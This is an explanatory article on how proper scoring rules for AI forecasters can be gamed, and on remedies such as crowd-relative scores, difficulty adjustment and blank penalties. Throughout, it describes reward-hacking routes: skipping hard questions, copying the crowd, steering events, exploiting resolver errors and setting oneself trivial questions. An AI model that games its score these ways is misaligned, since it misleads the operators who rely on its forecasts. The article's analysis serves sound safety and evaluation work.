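# Incentive problems in scoring AI forecasters on the resolution of their own forecasts

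## How is a forecaster scored, and what does an honest score assume?

A forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, gives probabilities for events whose outcome nobody yet knows. It is usually judged by comparing those probabilities with what happens. In the 1950s meteorologists worked out scoring formulas under which a forecaster that wants the best average score can do no better than report the probability it actually believes. Forecasting tournaments rely on these formulas, and AI developers now use them as the reward when they train language models to forecast.

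The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cannot influence which forecasts count towards its score, what happens in the world, or how outcomes are recorded. A forecaster that can influence any of these may be able to improve its score without predicting better, sometimes by misleading its readers or making the world worse but easier to predict.

AI forecasters are now good enough for this to matter in practice. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts of public events, regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026, their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity on its own benchmark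 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges AI to be at least as good as the best humans on ordinary questions, but still unproven on questions of the form "if we do this, what follows?"

### From question to score

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 7,000 questions built from news stories. One example is whether the Trump administration will announce, before March 1, 2026, that it is suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports.

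Someone first has to write the question and its resolution criteria, which are the rules for what counts as a yes and which sources are used to decide. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract because readers can interpret the same wording differently. If the administration cut the tariff to 25%, for example, one reader might count that as a partial suspension and another might not. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators also reject any question that staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it seems important enough to justify the effort.

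The forecaster then answers. Here the model sees only news published up to January 15, 2026, and returns a number between 0 and 1, say 0.3.

After the deadline, a resolver rules that the question came out yes or no, or that it is void. This ruling is called the resolution. The resolver may be a person, a vote, a data feed or another AI system. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they have two ways to void one. They call it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and they annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them, often because it rested on a false assumption. Forecasts on void questions receive no score. Turtel and colleagues use a fixed resolver that reads news from after January 15 and never sees the forecast, and they drop questions that have no clear answer.

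Finally, the resolver records the ruling as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The score depends only on the forecast of 0.3 and this recorded digit, not directly on what the administration did.

### Two scores that make honesty pay

The most obvious formula gives a forecaster points equal to the probability it assigned to whatever happened, but this rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of whether a fair die will land on six. Reporting the true chance, one in six, earns 0.72 points on average, while reporting 5% earns 0.80 and reporting 0% earns 0.83.

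A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, and "strictly proper" if doing so always makes it worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

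Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and r the probability that it reports. The Brier score is the squared gap between r and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so lower is better. A report of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. The forecaster expects a yes with probability p, so its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right contains r. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. A misreport adds the square of its distance from p to the expected penalty, so a report that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01, whatever the question.

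The logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. The expected score therefore peaks only at r = p.

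The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong. In practice, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, and Turtel and colleagues clip at the same points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers minimise the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, when they train large language models to predict text. The theory of proper scoring therefore applies to that training as well as to forecasting tournaments.

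Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares about its average score, and a prize for first place undermines that assumption. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it instead reports a probability above 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises its chance of winning, by its own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

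### Honest forecasters do better on easy questions

The other term in the Brier formula, p(1 − p), is the loss that an honest forecaster still expects. It measures how unpredictable the question is, and no report can reduce it. Waghmare and Ziegel call this part of a score the entropy, and they use "divergence" for the part that comes from misreporting. The logarithmic score also splits into these two parts.

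| True probability of yes | Expected Brier score of an honest forecaster | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.06 |

These differences are large compared with the penalty for misreporting a probability. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares the two directly. Reporting 20% when the true probability is 10% worsens a forecaster's expected score by 0.01, while moving from a 10% question to a 20% question worsens an honest forecaster's expected score by 0.07. Replacing a coin flip with a 1% question improves an honest forecaster's expected score by 0.24, as much as misstating a probability by 49 percentage points would worsen it.

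A low score can come from good forecasting or from predictable questions, and you can't tell which from the score alone. In Hoessly's simulations of medical risk, a perfect forecaster had a median Brier score of 0.168 on one group of patients. A forecaster that overstated the risks by ten points scored 0.064 on another group, whose outcomes were easier to predict.

Developers' gains from training are modest on this scale. Using the Brier score as the reward, Turtel and colleagues lowered their model's score on 965 unseen questions from 0.186 to 0.165. An honest forecaster would gain about as much if its questions changed from coin flips to events with a 65% chance. Turtel and colleagues tested both versions of the model on the same questions, so a change in questions does not explain their result. But a system free to affect its own mix of questions could improve its score that way instead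 of becoming more accurate, and quite possibly more easily. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster can benefit from skipping a question even when it knows the exact probability.

An evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) illustrates a slightly unusual form of the problem. The model chooses an answer and states its confidence in it. Under the plain Brier score, it could get a perfect score every time by naming an absurd answer and giving it 0%. The prompt's rule prevents this by subtracting a further full point whenever the answer is wrong, which gives the model a reason to name the most likely answer.

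### What the proof holds still

The algebra varies only the report r and holds everything else fixed. That requires four assumptions, each of which can fail.

1. The list of scored questions is there before the forecaster starts, and the forecaster cannot change it. (Failure: a forecaster that picks its own questions sticks to ones like whether the sun will rise tomorrow.)
2. The forecast has no effect on whether the question gets settled. (Failure: a company asks how likely a new product is to succeed, drops the product because the answer is discouraging, and never finds out.)
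3. The forecaster has no effect on the event. (Failure: a newspaper's AI predicts a run on a bank, and readers hurry to withdraw their money.)
4. The recorded outcome is the event. (Failure: a resolver trusts a mistaken headline, and the forecaster that foresaw the headline outscores the one that was right.)

The classical theory assumes most of this. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), Dawid and Musio describe a game against Nature: the forecaster quotes probabilities, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both. Nature always reveals the true outcome, which the quoted probabilities do not affect. This describes weather forecasting fairly well, but it fits forecasts about elections or share prices less well because those forecasts can influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues state that the honesty result assumes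 predictions cannot influence outcomes. They study performative prediction, where the forecast changes the probability of the predicted event.

Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if the difference between their scores depends only on the outcome, because such a difference never changes the best report. That reasoning assumes the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. For example, if a bonus for every yes is added to the Brier score, the rule remains proper and the incentives of a forecaster that only watches don't change, but a forecaster that can affect the event now has a reason to bring about a yes.

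Forecasting platforms routinely deal with milder versions of these failures. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, and warns that each day's weight must be set in advance. Its example is a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only as yes, so if the average left out the days after an early resolution, a forecaster could gain by claiming nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus also runs pairs of conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens and if it does not. Administrators annul the question whose condition was not met. This does no harm as long as the forecasts don't affect which condition is met.

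Recording errors are easier to measure. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents settle 1,499 questions and asked an expert to check 100 of the rulings by hand. Four were wrong. In two, the agents had confused yes and no, and in the other two they had ruled on questions they should have voided. If such errors are random, they mostly add noise. If a forecaster can foresee them, its best report is its probability for the resolver's ruling rather than for the event itself.

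### Exploiting a gap with and without a plan

To exploit a failed assumption on purpose, a forecaster has to understand how the scoring works, notice that the assumption fails and care about the result. People do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Language models sometimes get the information they would need to do something similar. For example, the prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* includes the scoring rule and an instruction to maximise the score.

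Training can produce the same behaviour without the model planning it. For each question, Turtel and colleagues have the model write eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They score all eight, subtract the group's average, and adjust the model so that attempts that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the tariff question resolved no and, for simplicity, the group had only two attempts, at 10% and 30%. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09 and the average is 0.05, so the adjustment makes the reasoning that led to 10% more likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so it would also reinforce an attempt that scored well because it made the outcome more predictable or because it anticipated the resolver's mistake.

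There is little to exploit in this experiment because the events were over before training began, the resolver never saw the forecasts, and the researchers chose the questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with the negative Brier score as the main part of their reward, also uses resolved questions. In FutureWorld, a system covered in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), the model instead answers questions that are still open and receives its reward once they resolve. Because the forecast comes before the event, it could affect the outcome, though a forecast that nobody acts on will hardly do so.

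Developers commonly save several versions of a model and keep the best. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that choosing by the size of each version's errors after release is a less obvious source of pressure to steer the world. A version whose predictions happened to make events more predictable would tend to be chosen, even if nothing inside it aimed for that effect.

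How far real training pushes systems this way is an empirical question, but the distinction between planning and selection affects what a safeguard has to do. A forecaster that plans can exploit a gap the first time it meets one. Selection favours exploiting a gap only if doing so raised scores during training or when developers compared versions, so closing gaps at those stages should remove the pressure. But a system that acquired the behaviour through selection may show no suspicious reasoning for an overseer to find.

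### Why AI safety researchers care about prediction

Systems that only predict have long been a candidate for safer AI, because they might provide much of the benefit of a very capable AI without pursuing goals of their own. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they conclude that even this narrow design is hard to make safe. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a proper scoring rule looks like the natural way to train a predictor, because it appears to reward only honest answers.

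*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recent version of the idea, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a prediction can influence events, as when an election forecast affects the result. One remedy they suggest is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. The 2026 paper calls a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Scoring a forecaster on how events turn out can give it such a stake if any of the four assumptions fails.

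One of the main jobs proposed for the Scientist AI is to act as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another AI's planned action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate were low enough. The guardrail's forecasts would therefore affect which of them can be checked. If it rated an action as too dangerous, the action would not happen, so no one could observe whether it would have caused harm.

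## What does a forecaster gain by answering only easy questions?

Most forecasting platforms let a forecaster leave questions blank, so it can change which forecasts count towards its score without influencing any event. Suppose it knows that five questions each have exactly a 5% chance of a yes and another five each have exactly a 50% chance. If it answers all ten honestly, it expects an average Brier score of about 0.149. If it answers only the five at 5%, its expected score improves to 0.0475, about a third as large, but readers get no forecasts for the other five questions.

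Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions such a forecaster should skip. An honest forecaster expects to score q(1 − q) on a question whose true probability is q. If its average so far is p(1 − p), with p below one half, then by their first theorem a new answer worsens that average, in expectation, whenever q lies between p and 1 − p. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 (p = 0.2) should therefore skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if it knows that probability exactly.

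The second theorem gives a narrower band of forecasts that are certain to worsen the forecaster's average score. If the average so far is b², any forecast between b and 1 − b misses by more than b whichever way the question resolves, so it scores worse than b². For an average of 0.16, b is 0.4 and the band runs from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 45% then scores 0.2025 at best. Every forecaster that has done better than always saying 50% has such a band.

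The threshold also tightens as the forecaster follows the rule. Once it has answered only questions it puts at 5%, its average score is 0.0475, and it should now decline a 10% question that it would have accepted before. At the limit, the forecaster answers only the most certain question available. Requiring a minimum number of answers limits this effect but doesn't change the incentive. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked for over 100 predictions from anyone hoping to become a "superforecaster", its title for the top 2%. Someone who wanted the title could look for the 100 easiest questions.

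A forecaster can also improve its score by waiting until a question becomes easy, since an event that is uncertain a week ahead may be nearly settled a few hours before the deadline. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, therefore excludes forecasts from the last three hours and uses the market price at each moment to gauge how predictable the event was. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) similarly compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the time.

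A forecaster can gain a lot by answering only easy questions, because scores vary far more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven language models, the question accounts for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% figure precisely, and it was 7.5% on a set of questions about armed conflict. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the share due to question difficulty at 62%.

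### What a blank should cost

Sempere and Lawsen's simplest remedy is to make every forecaster answer every question, which works within a single contest. But forecasters can still choose which contests to enter and which results to publicise, and two AI models released a year apart can't answer the same open questions. The rule also forces specialists to guess outside their field.

A platform can instead fill in the blanks itself. If it enters 50% for each missing answer, each blank receives a penalty of 0.25. An honest forecaster with correct probabilities never expects a larger penalty than that, so it gains nothing by skipping. Sempere and Lawsen suggest entering the crowd's median forecast until the forecaster gives its own. If the crowd's median is m and the true probability is q, leaving the blank adds (m − q)² to the expected penalty compared with answering q, so the forecaster loses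 by failing to correct a bad crowd forecast. The drawbacks are that a forecaster who never answers receives the crowd's score, and that forecasters get no credit for answering early, before there is much of a crowd to copy.

A third approach subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's. The unpredictable part, q(1 − q), appears in both scores and cancels. A forecaster that knows q then has an expected score of −(m − q)², where m is the crowd's forecast and lower is better. It gains nothing from a question being predictable, and expects to beat the crowd only when the crowd's forecast differs from q.

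The table applies these rules to the ten questions from the start of this section, assuming the crowd forecasts 10% when the true probability is 5%, and 60% when it is 50%. Lower scores are better under every rule.

| Scoring rule | Answers all ten | Answers only the five at 5% | Answers only the five at 50% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.1488 | 0.0475 | 0.2500 | the five at 5% |
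| Average, blanks filled with 50% | 0.1488 | 0.1488 | 0.2500 | all ten, or the five at 5% |
| Average, blanks filled with the crowd | 0.1488 | 0.1538 | 0.1500 | all ten |
| Average relative to the crowd | −0.0063 | −0.0025 | −0.0100 | the five at 50% |
| Sum relative to the crowd | −0.0625 | −0.0125 | −0.0500 | all ten |

Averaging relative scores reverses the original incentive, so the forecaster now skips easy questions, where the crowd is already nearly right. Under Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem, a forecaster should answer only if it expects to beat the crowd by more than it has on average so far. In their example, the crowd gives a 5% chance to an event that the forecaster knows will not happen. Reporting 0% would score −0.0025, but they observe that good forecasters average −0.05 or lower. Answering would worsen a good forecaster's average, so it skips the question and the crowd's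 forecast stays at 5%.

Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem, since every improvement on the crowd then adds to the total. But with plain Brier scores, which are penalties, a forecaster gets the best total by never answering. With a score that is positive whenever the forecaster beats chance, the best total goes to whoever answers the most easy questions. Metaculus's baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat 50%, is of this kind. By Murphy's formula for it, an honest forecaster earns on average about 92 points on a 1% question, 28 on a 20% question and none on a coin flip. An AI system can answer thousands of near-certain questions in a day, far more than a person has time for.

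### Copying the crowd

Sums of relative scores also have a weakness, which Sempere and Lawsen describe in their fourth theorem. If the platform subtracts the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores, rather than the score of their combined forecast, then a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should still answer it, by copying the crowd's mean.

Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 60%, and a third copies their mean of 40%. If the answer is yes, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the copier scores 0.36. If the answer is no, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the copier beats their average by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. In any crowd, a forecaster who copies the mean beats the others' average score by the variance of their forecasts, whatever the answer. Copying therefore helps most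 on the questions where people disagree most.

Logarithmic scores behave the same way. Metaculus' peer score compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the average logarithm of everyone else's. In the example, the copier would gain about 14 points if the question resolves yes and 6 if it resolves no.

Sempere and Lawsen describe how the points system that Metaculus used in 2021 could reward copying the community's forecasts. One of them, then among its top 50 forecasters, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median without any thought. They also found at least one top-ten forecaster who did worse per question than the community. Copying makes the crowd forecast slower to react to news, because new forecasts have to outweigh many stale copies of old ones. Sempere and Lawsen don't regard every near-copy as a problem, because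 a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it a little may still improve the crowd forecast.

Metaculus' defence at the time was partly that its points formula was hard to understand. In a reply to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, the 2020 forum version of the same work, a member of the Metaculus team described the formula as so complicated that it was a pain to game. That complexity may discourage people, but it would do much less to stop an AI system trained on its points total, since training can exploit a formula that the system doesn't understand.

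Researchers who analyse forecasts after the event often standardise scores within each question. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, did this with data from Good Judgment Open because users there could lower their Brier scores by choosing easier questions. They subtracted each question's mean score and divided by its standard deviation. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) only subtracts the mean, for AI systems that answered different questions.

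Dividing by the standard deviation is safe for analysis, but it is dangerous in a reward because the standard deviation depends on the outcome, so the adjusted score is no longer proper. For example, if a forecaster believes 5% and its two rivals say 2% and 10%, the rivals' scores have a standard deviation of 0.0048 if the answer is no and 0.0752 if it is yes. Dividing by these makes an error count about 16 times as much when the answer is no, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting roughly 0.3% instead of 5%.

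### When choosing questions is useful

An epidemiologist who answers only questions about disease is also selecting questions, and there is no reason to discourage that. Sempere and Lawsen accept that selection can direct a forecaster's attention to where it does the most good. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, advises forecasters to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help. Sempere and Lawsen are less keen on this advice, at least when somebody needs answers to the other questions.

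The formulas above give a reasonable way to tell a specialist from a forecaster that is inflating its score. A specialist picks questions where (m − q)² is large, meaning that it knows something the crowd doesn't, while a forecaster inflating its score picks questions where q(1 − q) is small. The two can look alike because a specialist's questions may also be easy for the specialist, but a score relative to the crowd distinguishes them.

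Whether a forecaster should be allowed to skip questions also depends on the user's needs. A newspaper that collects forecasts from many people can let each of them specialise, but an operator who relies on one AI system to judge whether actions are dangerous can't let it skip the hard cases. Between these extremes, an operator can set a fixed penalty for answering "I don't know". If the penalty is 0.09, a forecaster with correct probabilities answers only when it is at least 90% sure of yes or of no. A fixed penalty at least lets the operator choose how much a blank counts, whereas under a plain average each blank in effect counts as the forecaster's average score so far.

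### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, the benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has to rank forecasters that never saw the same questions. Every two weeks it asks 500 yes-or-no questions, half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated from data series such as share prices. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain, plain Brier scores worked while everyone answered the same questions and broke down once they didn't. The benchmark now uses

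adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Questions from data series have no price, so the benchmark fits a two-way fixed-effects model. This model treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and leftover error, and estimates them all together. A question counts as difficult if most forecasters did worse on it than they usually do. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a related method from exam design, estimating each person's expertise together with the features of each event.

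The superforecasters' record shows why scores need correcting for question difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed ForecastBench's scores from its public data. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved from their 2024 session, which looks worse than the 0.0769 that market prices scored across the whole pool of questions. But the market scored 0.1003 on those same 57 questions. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which is better than the market's 0.0769. Dominus also reports the institute's own simulations, in which rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

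Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √average score), so higher is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* at first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. The claim fails for a single question with no difficulty adjustment, because the square root cancels the square and the index becomes 100 times the probability given to what happened, which is the formula that rewards exaggeration. Murphy notes that the index approaches properness as the number of questions grows.

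Entrants to ForecastBench can't gain much by leaving questions blank, because the benchmark requires them to answer 95% of the questions and enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

The first is copying the market price, since the main leaderboard lets entrants see a price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the leading AI entry, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. According to Dominus, a forecaster that always submitted the price it saw would have scored 70.93 on the index in August 2026, as good as or better than three quarters of the leaderboard. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were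 the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI, both well above the copier's score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose giving models the market data openly and measuring only their edge over it.

The adjustment also doesn't remove every benefit of a favourable mix of questions. Dominus grouped 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average entry did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. The gap between the groups closest to and furthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. With the adjustment, a forecaster free to choose would therefore prefer contested questions to safe ones. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from their mix of questions in this way and found almost no effect.

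Comparisons across time depend on the statistical model remaining accurate. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues linked them through other models that shared questions with each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable as the 2024 human forecasts age. The superforecasters' displayed index also fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen.

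A forecaster might try to manipulate the difficulty estimates. Sempere and Lawsen describe one who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to forecast badly on the questions she has answered, which improves any score that compares her with the crowd. A fixed-effects model would discount accounts that forecast badly on every question. It would have more trouble with accounts that forecast badly on only a few chosen questions and normally on the rest, because those few questions would look hard.

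### Rare events barely move an average

Requiring forecasters to answer every question and adjusting for difficulty make a comparison fairer, but they don't determine which skills it rewards. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions at a probability of 50% and 50 questions about rare events at 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the other questions, so its average score is 0.125. Another answers 5% on every rare event but lowers its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.099, and it ranks higher because lower scores are better.

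Even perfect forecasts of the rare events could not have closed that gap. Always saying 5% already scores 0.0475 on them, so perfect forecasts would improve the overall average by only 0.024, while better forecasts of the coin flips could improve it by up to 0.125. If the rare events are earthquakes or AI accidents, the benchmark has ranked the less useful forecaster first. Subtracting each question's difficulty doesn't change the gap, because both forecasters answered the same questions and the same amount is subtracted from both scores.

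The logarithmic score gives more weight to rare events. Suppose the second forecaster reaches its 0.15 by separating the coin flips into events at 18% and events at 82%. The average logarithmic penalties are then nearly equal, at 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration, a check on whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* calls for separate results for different groups of questions. That seems the better protection, because any single average implies a judgement about which errors matter, and here that judgement depends on an accidental mix of questions.

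### When the forecaster writes its own questions

AI systems can now write forecasting questions in bulk, and the same system might both propose a question and answer it. Requiring the system to answer every question then doesn't stop it from answering only easy ones, because it wrote the questions. It can ask a thousand times whether the sun will rise tomorrow, or ask questions that look serious but have equally certain answers, such as whether a large country will still have a central bank next month.

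Difficulty adjustment also fails if only one forecaster answers each question, because the fixed-effects model can't separate the effect of easy questions from the effect of good forecasts.

The only difficulty estimate left is the forecaster's own. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score its own probabilities imply, which is r(1 − r) for a report of r. Using this comparison as a reward would encourage the forecaster to choose trivial questions and understate its confidence, even though it seems to allow for easy questions by expecting a very good score from a report of 1%. If the forecaster believes p, the report expected to beat its own implied score by the most is halfway between p and 50%. On the sunrise question, the forecaster does best by reporting 75%. It then scores 0.0625 where its report implied 0.1875, and no less certain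 question could earn it a larger margin.

Developers who train models by self-play in mathematics and programming have faced a version of this problem. One copy of a model sets tasks and another tries to solve them. A common remedy is to reward the setter most when the solver succeeds about half the time, and not at all when a task is trivial or impossible. This works fairly well in mathematics, because a problem that the solver gets right half the time is usually one it can learn from.

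In forecasting, the same reward for intermediate difficulty replaces the sunrise question with the coip flip. For example, a question about whether the last digit of tomorrow's share index will be odd has exactly the difficulty being rewarded, but nobody can learn anything from it. If the system computes difficulty from its own reports, the reward again encourages it to move them towards 50%.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* distinguishes these cases by measuring a question's difficulty separately from how much the systems disagree about it. It calculates difficulty from the uncertainty of the systems' combined forecast. The sunrise question has low difficulty and no disagreement. Every competent forecaster says 50% on the odd-digit question, so it has maximum difficulty but also no disagreement. If the proposer were rewarded for disagreement, neither question would earn a reward.

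A proposer could still create disagreement by wording a question so vaguely that forecasters interpret it differently. To prevent this, the proposer's reward should depend on how far the better forecasts beat a fixed reference forecast once the question resolves. The expected gain is again (m − q)², with m now the reference forecast, and it is zero for both sunrises and coin flips. The proposer can then gain only by finding questions on which the reference is badly informed, such as the opening hours of a shop that the reference system never looked up. A stronger reference makes such questions harder to find, but even a perfect one wouldn't show whether anyone needed the answer. To account for that, somebody other than the scored forecaster has to choose the questions, or at least draw them at random from a list that the forecaster can't edit.

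## What goes wrong when only some questions get settled?

A forecaster can answer every question on a list and still end up with a misleading record, because some of the questions may not have resolved when the forecasts are scored. Suppose 100 claims of the form "X will happen before 2036" are written at the start of 2026. Each has a 30% chance of coming true, including a 10% chance in the first year. A year later, about ten have resolved yes. The rest are still open, because none of them can resolve no until 2036.

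Anyone who scores the settled claims sees only ten yeses. A perfect forecaster, which gave each claim a 30% probability, gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, while one that gives every claim 100% gets a perfect score. Training on those ten claims would teach a model to forecast 100%.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose the forecaster believes a claim with probability p, and the claim enters the scored set with probability a if it is true and b if it is false. Writing S(r, yes) and S(r, no) for the scores that a report of r can receive, the expected score is

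p·a·S(r, yes) + (1 − p)·b·S(r, no).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of a forecaster that believes the probability of a yes is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), so that is the best report under any strictly proper rule. It is the probability of a yes given that the question has settled, and its odds are the true odds multiplied by a/b.

In the example, a is one third and b is zero, so the best report is 100%. The distortion is milder for a company that learns of 80% of its flawed components within a year, because they fail, but confirms only 20% of the sound ones, through routine inspection. The ratio of a to b is then four, and a forecaster trained on the settled cases would report about a 31% chance of a flaw when the true chance is 10%.

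Waiting a few more years doesn't remove the bias from the claims about 2036. By 2031 perhaps twenty will have come true, but every settled claim will still be a yes. The bias is also easy to miss in a mixed dataset. If 900 other questions all settle within the year and 30% of them resolve yes, adding ten settled claims about 2036 gives 280 yeses out of 910, or 30.8%, barely above the original rate. But a language model can learn from the deadlines in the questions that a distant deadline means yes.

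Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on Metaculus. Of 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024, 35 had a scheduled date still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 were only 1.7% of the events, but including them raised the frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

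### Leaks in backtests

Backtests have the same problem, and a clever forecaster can exploit it. To avoid waiting months for answers, researchers ask a model past questions and try to restrict it to what was known at the time. They can only use questions whose answers they now have, so the fact that a question was included can reveal its answer.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. The same reasoning gives a yes for whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, a question in a dataset of events that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset settled early in this way. In another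 dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to anyone who knew the settlement date.

These shares are small but not negligible. If a model's average Brier score is about 0.19 and it gets a perfect score on a tenth of typical questions without forecasting any better, its average improves by 0.019, nearly as much as the 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues' model gained from training.

Questions written afterwards from news reports leak their answers in another way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. The same bias keeps other questions from being written. Few articles mention a company after it shuts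 down, so nobody writes a question about its revenue two quarters later, which would be zero.

To test how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone, without news articles. It was over 80% accurate on the yes-or-no questions in this dataset, where guessing would get 50%, and up to 80% accurate on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote before the events, the same method was only 55% and 59% accurate. The small model can hardly have been forecasting, so most of its success must come from how the questions were selected and worded.

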